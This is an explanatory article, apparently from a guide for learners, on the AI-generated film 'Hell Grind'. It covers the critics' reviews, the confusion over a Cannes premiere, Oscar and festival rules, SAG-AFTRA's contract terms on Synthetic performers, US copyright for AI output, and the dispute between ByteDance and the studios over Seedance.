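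The voices, which the crew had described only in words, were less consistent, but the human moments caused the most trouble. The New York reviewer felt real sadness when Roco, looking at a photo of his kidnapped love interest, remembered their childhood in an orphanage. That sadness ended midway through the flashback, when the characters all began laughing in unison with their eyes wide open. Barlow remembered a character who said "Cool!" when about to die.

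*В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026), a report by the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta on a Moscow screening, is the outlier. Its writer thought viewers couldn't tell the characters from living people. The director told the audience that the team had specified the weather in its prompts, including how the rain fell and the wind blew.

The response online was closer to the Western reviews. According to Notebookcheck, viewers acknowledged the technical progress but mostly disliked the film.

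### How much of this is the prompts' fault

Higgsfield says people wrote nearly all of the script. If so, the fault that bothered reviewers most came from the script rather than the video prompts, and better descriptions of lenses or lighting would not have fixed it.

JoBlo's critic didn't entirely believe the company. The film's one Black character says "yo" and "dawg" in almost every sentence, and the critic suspected that the filmmakers, who are from Kazakhstan, had used AI either to write some of the dialogue or to translate it. If they used it to translate, a person could have written good lines that the language model then made sound like a chatbot's. The critic thought the film would probably have worked better in the filmmakers' own language.

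The other faults have more varied causes. These are guesses, based on how the crew worked:

| Fault | Likely source | Would a better prompt help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clichéd slang, "Cool!" | Script or translation | No |
| Changing accent | A new voice description for every clip | A little, but a recording would help more |
| Laughing in unison | Prompt, model or choice of take | Perhaps |
| Odd eyes | Model | Rarely, though more attempts might |
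| Weightless fights | Model and weak choreography | Partly |

The laughter is the most interesting case for a learner. A prompt like "the children laugh" gives every child the same action, but a writer could have one start late and another only smile. It's also possible that the prompt was fine and the directors picked the wrong take. If the film's open project includes the rejected clips, as Higgsfield says, a student could check them to find out.

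The Academy mainly teaches the visual side of filmmaking, which "Hell Grind" already did fairly well. Its training in spotting flaws might have helped the makers catch the laughter, but it concentrates on pictures and wouldn't help them catch a bad line. "Blockbuster 4K" shows learners how the makers wrote the script with Claude, but the course is only 40 minutes long and also covers the assets and every scene. It is odd to give the script so little time when the dialogue in the company's first feature was so poor.

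### The film as a demonstration

Higgsfield says it made the film to show what the technology can do. In the company's press release for the trailer, Mashrabov called the film a signal to the industry and a showcase. JoBlo's critic and Barlow partly accept this, and both describe the film as a proof of concept.

Bleasdale goes further and argues that the quality of a pioneering film hardly matters. The Lumière brothers' film of a train arriving at a station had no story, and Bleasdale considers "The Jazz Singer", the first talkie, a rotten film. He worries that "Hell Grind" can win Higgsfield business just by being cheap and good enough.

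The reply is a good answer to the complaint that the film is tedious, but it is less effective against the company's claims for the film. Mashrabov wrote on LinkedIn that this was the first AI film to sustain "character consistency, world coherence, and narrative arc" over a whole feature. The reviews support the claim about characters but are split on the narrative. Barlow found the story coherent, while TheWrap reported criticism of a nonsensical plot. JoBlo's critic noticed that the film divides neatly into segments of about 20 minutes, like the web series it began as.

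The warmest praise comes from people with a stake in the film. Chuck Russell, whose company is Higgsfield's partner, said it made him empathise with the characters, which AI projects almost never do. In a behind-the-scenes video described by Creative Bloq, Adilet Abish, one of the directors, talks about being moved to tears.

Higgsfield can also point out that the tools keep improving. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of TCL's First Commercially Streaming AI Movies* reports that at an earlier premiere of AI shorts from the television maker, some directors couldn't keep a character looking the same or match the sound to the lips. Barlow recalls that films at an AI festival in Venice in 2025 typically lasted about five minutes. A year later, Higgsfield had a feature with consistent characters. Its users have since got a newer version of Seedance and can attach far more references to a shot,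 so a crew repeating the project now would probably get better pictures.

The script was arguably the weakest part of "Hell Grind", and a newer video model would not have fixed it. For "The Cully Hill Boys", Higgsfield used a screenplay by Timothy Planagan, who had worked in independent film, according to Boykey Sidley.

### Did it premiere at Cannes?

"Hell Grind" was not part of the Cannes Film Festival. Much of the confusion came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the film was debuting there. In the Futurism article *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, Landymore describes not finding the film on the official schedule and asking the organisers about it. A spokesperson replied that it was "not screened as part of the official Festival de Cannes program" and that third parties had organised the event.

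Higgsfield did little to prevent the misunderstanding. In a LinkedIn post announcing the premiere, Mashrabov described Cannes as the room where new cinema "gets legitimized". Landymore quotes the post as saying the film premiered "at Cannes", while The A.V. Club and Ruimy quote it as "in Cannes", which would be true of a screening at any cinema in the town. Either Mashrabov edited the post or someone misquoted it. The director John Washburn replied to Mashrabov that the Cinéma Olympia isn't a festival venue and that the implication was misleading.

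After Landymore's article came out, the company said it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, which it called an "accredited component of the Cannes ecosystem". Landymore replied that the market, which once screened "Sharknado", has a business relationship with the festival but no meaningful selection process, and will screen any film whose makers pay enough.

The company's defence and the festival's statement can both be true. JoBlo's critic described a market screening, and Ruimy wrote that the film played first at the third-party event and then at the market. Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* (2026) lists two other Seedance projects at the market, the shorts "The Golden Tomb Seeker" and "Series Tower".

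No festival programmer chose the film. Selection would have been some independent evidence of its quality, but a market screening only shows that Higgsfield wanted buyers and journalists to see it.

### Later AI features

"Dreams of Violets", by Ash Koosha, did play at a major festival, Tribeca in New York. *‘Dreams of Violets’ Review* describes it as the first entirely AI-generated film that a major festival had programmed. It cost $2,000, while "Hell Grind" cost about 250 times as much.

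The film's selection didn't win over the critics. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called the film, which dramatises oppression in Iran, an insult to filmmakers and to the Iranians whose deaths it depicts. The reviewer was also concerned about how such footage manipulates viewers and distorts real events. "Hell Grind" largely avoids that problem because viewers are unlikely to mistake its underworld for news footage.

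"Gods Don't Give Gifts", a dystopian anthology by Zack London, opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, describes London as the AI artist behind the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), CBS News called the film the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. That may be true only in the United States, since Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentions a film about Genghis Khan that Russian cinemas had already shown and that its promoters also called the first AI feature. "Fully AI" also slightly overstates the case, because the musician Grimes briefly appears in person.

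London's production looks much more like ordinary filmmaking than Higgsfield's did. About 31 people worked on the film, and London says they worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all of them stayed the whole year, that would be nearly 97,000 hours. The 15 people on "Hell Grind" would have worked about 2,500 hours in their two weeks of generation, even at 12 hours a day. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of London's team probably didn't stay the whole year and Higgsfield's two weeks exclude the writing and the first episode. But the gap would still be large after any reasonable correction.

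London also used human actors for every voice, and the team included a co-writer, composers and foley artists, who make sound effects by hand. These are sensible things to spend money on, given what reviewers disliked about "Hell Grind". But relying on a team fits poorly with the prediction by Mikhail Kumarov, one of Higgsfield's directors, that "the future is one person making a whole film".

It is too early to say whether the extra work made a better film. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, found no critics' reviews after the opening weekend and only mixed comments from the public. One viewer praised the voice acting and felt connected to the characters. Another thought the film looked mostly beautiful but felt sleepy because the story was lacking. Camp warns that nobody can tell whether these commenters had seen the film. The wide release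 due on 22 January 2027 should produce better evidence.

JoBlo's critic was more hopeful about combining AI with real actors, writers and technicians, as the director Doug Liman is doing on a film about Bitcoin. The Academy course closest to this approach is "Add AI VFX to Real Footage". At 12 minutes, it is the shortest of the four film courses, but it may be the most useful for someone who already has a camera and friends willing to act. The actors would supply the faces, voices and timing, which were the weakest results of the prompts for "Hell Grind".

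### What festivals and the Oscars allow

Fable Studios, which produced London's film, wanted an Oscar nomination. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) reported in October that the studio would submit the film for best animated feature and planned billboards and advance screenings for voters. In November, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which runs the Oscars, ruled the film ineligible for that category. Inquisitr reports that the organization's rules define animation as a human craft. The film is not among the 38 titles in the organization's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026).

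El Khyat (2026) reported in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* on 26 November that the producer intended to appeal. Camp quotes a milder statement from Edward Saatchi, Fable's chief executive, who said the company respected the decision and looked forward to people seeing the film. Saatchi still presents it to cinemas as animation because he thinks that makes their owners more comfortable.

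The ruling covers one category. Creative Bloq reported in May that the Oscars' organisers had also changed their rules so that generative AI can't win awards for acting or writing. Under the rules as reported, a screenplay by a person could presumably still compete even if AI made all the film's images. It is less clear whether a script like that of "Hell Grind" could, since Mashrabov says AI wrote a few short moments of it.

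Some festivals have stricter rules. From 2027, the Manchester Animation Festival will reject any competition film if a generative model created or transformed any part of the final moving image, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans Generative AI Films for 2027* (2026). Entrants who break the rule won't get their fee back, and the festival might not review their films. The rule concerns what appears on screen, so a filmmaker could probably still use an AI assistant to plan a hand-drawn film.

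Manchester's rule would exclude all the films discussed here, along with anything a learner makes by adding AI effects to real footage. But Tribeca was willing to programme "Dreams of Violets", and the contests in Astana and on Higgsfield's own site are specifically for AI films. A learner who hopes to enter festivals should check their rules before generating any shots, particularly for animation.

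## What the methods mean for film jobs and for rights

"Hell Grind" employed directors, cinematographers and editors, but no actors or set builders. That worries many film workers. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, acknowledged many members' fear that jobs for working-class actors will become much scarcer if studios adopt AI performers on a large scale.

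Higgsfield replies that machines won't replace people. De Silva told TheWrap that they are good at simplifying complex tasks, but that "art doesn't exist without a storyteller". This is a fair answer to anyone who expects AI to write and direct films by itself, but it is less reassuring for others on a set, such as stunt performers, who could lose work even if films still need storytellers.

De Silva also said that Higgsfield has helped filmmakers with reshoots and visual effects. Crews and effects artists are normally paid for that work. An AI reshoot might save a scene the production couldn't afford to film again, or it might replace a day of paid work for 50 people. De Silva didn't distinguish between these cases.

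In a post it later deleted, Higgsfield advertised that its tool had ended more than 20 creative jobs. That claim is hard to reconcile with de Silva's assurance, though it isn't a measurement of job losses, and the number could refer to occupations or to individual people.

### Who is losing work

Some actors in short dramas are already losing roles to AI characters, according to Westfield, and post-production teams are using AI for de-aging and other effects. The big studios seem further behind. In May, two studio sources told TheWrap that using synthetic performers was still hypothetical for them. If both reports are right, AI reached the cheaper productions first, which would make sense because they have the least money for actors.

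Advertising workers may be more likely to lose work than film workers. Mashrabov says that since May, brands including Dollar Shave Club have built systems that generate several marketing videos a day. The Next Web reports that social media teams use Higgsfield's tools to keep up with demand and depend less on expensive creative agencies. It adds that the press release doesn't mention the people who lose this work.

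Mashrabov told SaaStr that agencies were a large part of Higgsfield's business, so some may be keeping their clients but hiring fewer freelance editors and camera crews. A brand that now makes several videos a day would never have ordered that many from an agency, so many of those videos probably don't replace agency work.

None of these reports counts the jobs lost. A fall in total film employment wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because studios also cut jobs when they commission fewer series or move a shoot to a country with better tax breaks. Comparing occupations would help to separate the causes. When a production moves abroad, carpenters and storyboard artists at home can both lose work. Image models can draw storyboards but can't build sets, so if AI is the cause, storyboard artists should lose work before carpenters do.

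Production budgets give a rough idea of the wages at stake. "Hell Grind" had less than $100,000 left after computing costs. Chuck Russell estimated that making similar material traditionally would cost at least $5 million. If half of that had gone on wages, Higgsfield would have to make at least 25 films on the "Hell Grind" budget to pay people the same amount. "The Cully Hill Boys" had about $1 million left after computing costs, so two or three films like it could pay as much, though some of that money presumably went on licensing the stars' likenesses.

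This calculation applies only to films that somebody would otherwise have made conventionally. If nobody would have financed "Hell Grind" as an ordinary film, its 15 jobs were a gain. The effect on employment therefore depends on how often AI films replace conventional ones, which can't be determined from one film's budget.

There is some anecdotal evidence of demand for people with AI skills. After the New York screening, Westfield's reviewer thought talented prompters might soon be "coveted players in Hollywood", but that is only an impression. pjace's complaint about the major studio that wanted an advertisement within days is slightly better evidence, because that studio was trying to buy something. "Gods Don't Give Gifts" employed about 31 people, but many of them did traditional jobs such as composing and voice acting. De Silva declined to describe Higgsfield's Hollywood customers in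 detail, so we can't use them to judge how much film work there is for the Academy's graduates.

### What the actors' union won

SAG-AFTRA negotiated new limits on AI performers in its 2026 contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it by 91.42% to 8.58%, according to the union's announcement, reprinted as *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026). Turnout was 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted yes.

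The contract calls an AI performer a "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the definition. A character is a Synthetic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- A generative AI system created it.
- It fills a role for which the producer has hired no human performer.
- The producer intends it to look like a human performer, and it clearly does.
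- It isn't recognisable as a particular real person.
- No human voices it.

Much of the cast of "Hell Grind" would come close to meeting the definition, since Seedance supplied the voices as well as the faces. But Barlow thought that nothing in the film looked real, so a producer could argue that its characters fail the third condition because they don't give a clear impression of being human. The rule might then miss less convincing characters while covering more convincing ones. The characters in "Gods Don't Give Gifts" would fail the last condition because they have human voices. A studio that did the same would preserve the voice work but not the on-camera work.

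Under the contract, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that they don't intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it adds this value compared with a digital replica, which is an AI copy of a real performer who has to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that replicas and Synthetics have very similar capabilities. That should make the test hard to pass, because a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would have to explain why a replica couldn't do it.

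Before using a Synthetic, a producer has to notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. That is a nuisance for a normal production, and it would be twice as long as "Hell Grind" took to generate.

The two sides didn't define "significant additional value", which is the deal's weak point. A producer might claim that the money saved on actors paid for better effects, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that counts. RedShark News reports that the deal has critics inside the union. The union had been expected to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, under which a producer using a Synthetic would pay the equivalent of an actor's wages into a compensation fund. The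 studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter.

I think the tax would have protected better against cost-cutting, because it would have removed the saving without anyone having to argue about value. The agreed version relies on producers worrying about delay and damages. Crabtree-Ireland says openly that the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent", but it will work only until producers learn from the first few arbitrations what they can do without penalty.

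If a performer supplies an existing replica, the producer must now pay at least the day rate for using it, plus any residuals a human performance would earn. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, producers will need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. Producers can't use replicas to get around a strike when the performer could have refused to work.

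Short dramas, where actors are already losing roles, have much weaker protections. If a studio in the alliance starts making these "vertical programs" on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for a meeting about terms. If the meeting fails, the union may publish recommendations for people negotiating on their own. Until then, looser terms with negotiable pay apply.

The contract also covers only performers and some related jobs, such as choreographers, so it doesn't directly protect editors or effects artists. It wouldn't bind a learner making a film at home or any company that hasn't signed it.

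### What a learner owns

Higgsfield's *Who owns my generations, and can I use them commercially?* says the company doesn't claim ownership of prompts or results and that every user may sell what they make, though the free plan may be an exception, according to Creatify. In a summary of the terms that took effect on 27 August, Higgsfield (2026) adds that users keep these rights after they cancel.

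But these terms bind only Higgsfield and its customer. Copyright lets an owner stop strangers from copying a work, and a company can't create it by contract. If the law gives a clip no copyright, the learner may sell it, but so may anyone else who gets a copy.

In the United States, copyright probably doesn't protect a clip made from a prompt alone. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Merely providing prompts doesn't meet that standard, but someone can meet it by creatively arranging or changing the output, or by adding their own work that remains visible in the result.

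The Office's reasoning is close to the Academy's lesson about the gaps that a model fills in. The Office takes those gaps to mean that the user hasn't controlled the expression. It limits this conclusion to current technology, according to Publishers Weekly, and wants each case judged individually. It might therefore reach a different conclusion about a tool that followed a detailed prompt exactly.

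Making more attempts doesn't strengthen a copyright claim. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) explains that the Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to the "sweat of the brow" argument, the idea that hard work earns a copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in the Feist case. On this view, the 64 generations behind each final shot in the first episode of "Hell Grind" would not support a claim, though choosing and ordering the shots might.

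The courts haven't settled the harder cases. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted copyright for a picture made entirely by an AI system. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that the refusal left a 2025 appeals court ruling in place without the Supreme Court addressing whether copyright requires a human author. Indie Shorts Mag's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Film?* (2026) therefore overstates the refusal's effect when it says the Court "solidified" that requirement.

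Jason Allen's case is closer to what the Academy's learners do. Allen used more than 600 prompts in the AI image generator Midjourney to make an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He sued after the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq, he argues that so much refinement shows originality and that an AI model is a creative tool like a camera. In January 2026, the Office responded by asking the court to decide the case in its favour, in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) came out.

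Even a win for Allen would be little help to someone who copies a prompt. If detailed prompting can make someone a picture's author, that person is presumably whoever worked out the prompt. That might help the directors of "Hell Grind", although they would have to explain how much of the text Claude wrote.

A long, original prompt could have its own copyright as a piece of writing, while a short camera template probably has very little to protect. Running a copied prompt on Higgsfield's site should be safe, since the company invites people to do so. Without a stated licence, reprinting dozens of long prompts in a paid course would be riskier.

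### A worked example

Suppose a learner copies a "Hell Grind" prompt for the museum steps and replaces Jax with a new character that Soul Cast generated. The learner makes 20 clips and keeps four. They write a conversation between the thief and a guard, record two friends reading it, and cut the clips to fit the dialogue. In one shot, they paint a mural on the museum wall by hand.

Under the Office's approach, the US copyright would probably divide like this:

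| Part of the scene | Who would own the copyright? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the copied prompt | Not the learner | Somebody else wrote it |
| The four clips, as generated | Probably nobody | A prompt alone doesn't give enough control |
| The written dialogue | The learner | It is ordinary human writing |
| The recording | The learner and the friends, depending on what they agreed | It is a human performance |
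| The painted mural | The learner | It is a creative change to the output |
| The choice and order of shots | Probably the learner | It is a creative arrangement |

The finished scene could therefore be protected by copyright even though most of its pictures aren't. In a similar example from the Office's report, quoted by The TMCA, a film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable "even if the AI effects and artwork separately are not".

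A rival couldn't copy the whole scene or reuse its dialogue, but could probably use the plain shot of the thief on the steps in an advertisement. If the learner publishes the scene as an Open Project to get a grant, this becomes easier because anyone can see the assets.

Writing a new prompt instead of copying one wouldn't change the second row of the table, so the learner loses very little in copyright terms by copying, at least under the current rules. The learner would gain more by drawing the thief by hand and using the drawing as the reference. If the drawing were still recognisable in the clips, the learner would keep the rights to that part of them. The learner loses this advantage with the Academy's usual method, which is to generate the character first and then animate it. "Add AI VFX to Real Footage" is better in this respect, because the learner starts with footage they shot themselves.

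By the same reasoning, the human-written script and the edit of "Hell Grind" probably have US copyright, but many individual shots probably don't. Higgsfield may have given away less than it seems when it opened the film's files, because it might never have been able to stop people in the US from copying those shots. Other countries may treat the shots differently.

### The studios' dispute over Seedance

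A learner's clip can also infringe someone else's rights. Seedance 2.0, the ByteDance model behind "Hell Grind", has been central to a large dispute over this. It launched on 12 February 2026. Within days, users were sharing clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Disney accused ByteDance of "hijacking" its characters, and Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent legal demands.

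On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance its own letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the association's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The association objected to the phrase "by users", arguing in its letter, which ArcaMax quotes, that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' films without consent and then released it without guardrails.

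The two complaints need different remedies. A filter can stop a user from generating Darth Vader, but it does nothing about films that ByteDance may already have used for training.

In March, US senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn demanded that ByteDance shut down Seedance 2.0, calling it a threat to the "economic livelihoods of our creative community" (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). ByteDance instead paused the global rollout, then relaunched the model with filters for protected characters, a block on real faces, and watermarks that identify clips as AI-generated. Atlas Cloud (2026), a vendor that followed the dispute, found that US users got access on 7 April and that no studio had sued over the model by 16 July.

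On 17 August, the same day Higgsfield announced its funding round, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed a memorandum of understanding. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) describes it as an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards on ByteDance's video and image models. In Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), both sides call their months of talks constructive and promise to keep working together.

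TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reports that the two sides didn't readily share specific details, so it is hard to tell how much the studios won. Their public statements discuss guardrails but mention no payment for past training and no licence for the films. The original complaint about training therefore seems to remain open, even if the studios have decided not to press it for now.

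A separate lawsuit against ByteDance may test some of the same issues. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported in October that the company must face claims that it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo. The case may not involve Seedance, but a ruling on scraped training videos could affect how other rights holders approach ByteDance.

The more immediate problem for learners is that a clip may look too much like something from an existing film. Higgsfield makes users responsible for checking that their content doesn't infringe anyone's rights. It offers protection against third-party claims only on its Enterprise plan, so a student on the $19 plan would have to deal with a complaint without that protection. Using a published prompt doesn't reduce the risk, because running it again could produce a character that looks more like a famous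 one than anything in "Hell Grind" does.

Higgsfield has a content-scoring feature that may help. In an article on Radar, Mashrabov describes it as a practical way for creators to "understand their outputs before final production". A warning from it would be useful, but creators couldn't treat a good score as a legal opinion.

### Using real people's faces

"The Cully Hill Boys" has a clearer basis for using real people, because its four stars licensed their likenesses to Higgsfield. A fully AI film can still pay people for their faces. But these stars were already famous, and a working actor whose face wouldn't draw an audience has much less to license.

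"Hell Grind" is less straightforward. Barlow thought most of the cast looked like blends of famous actors, and one main character sometimes looked "a little too much like Naomi Watts". This is one viewer's impression, and it doesn't show that anyone used a picture of Watts. A model trained on many films could produce a face like a well-known actor's without anyone asking for it, or the likeness could be a coincidence.

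ByteDance's block on real faces might not catch this. A filter can compare an uploaded photograph with real people, but an invented face may resemble an actor only from certain angles. The union's contract doesn't clearly resolve the problem either. A character isn't a Synthetic if viewers can identify the actor, and it then looks more like an unauthorised replica. If the face only seems familiar, the character probably counts as a Synthetic, and the actor gets nothing.

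Likeness law also varies between US states, so a film could be legal in one and not in another. Someone who notices a strong resemblance would do best to change the character sheet before generating any video. A face is easy to replace in one still picture, but after 50 finished shots the change could mean remaking most of the film.

The lead in "Hell Grind" has the face of a Higgsfield employee, who presumably agreed to appear in this film but may not have agreed to appear in other people's. Higgsfield's terms forbid users to upload or use a picture of another person without that person's permission, so a learner who wants to reuse the film's files to put its hero in a new film would need to know whether the employee's consent covers that. The simplest solution is to keep the camera work and lighting from the published prompt and use a different face.
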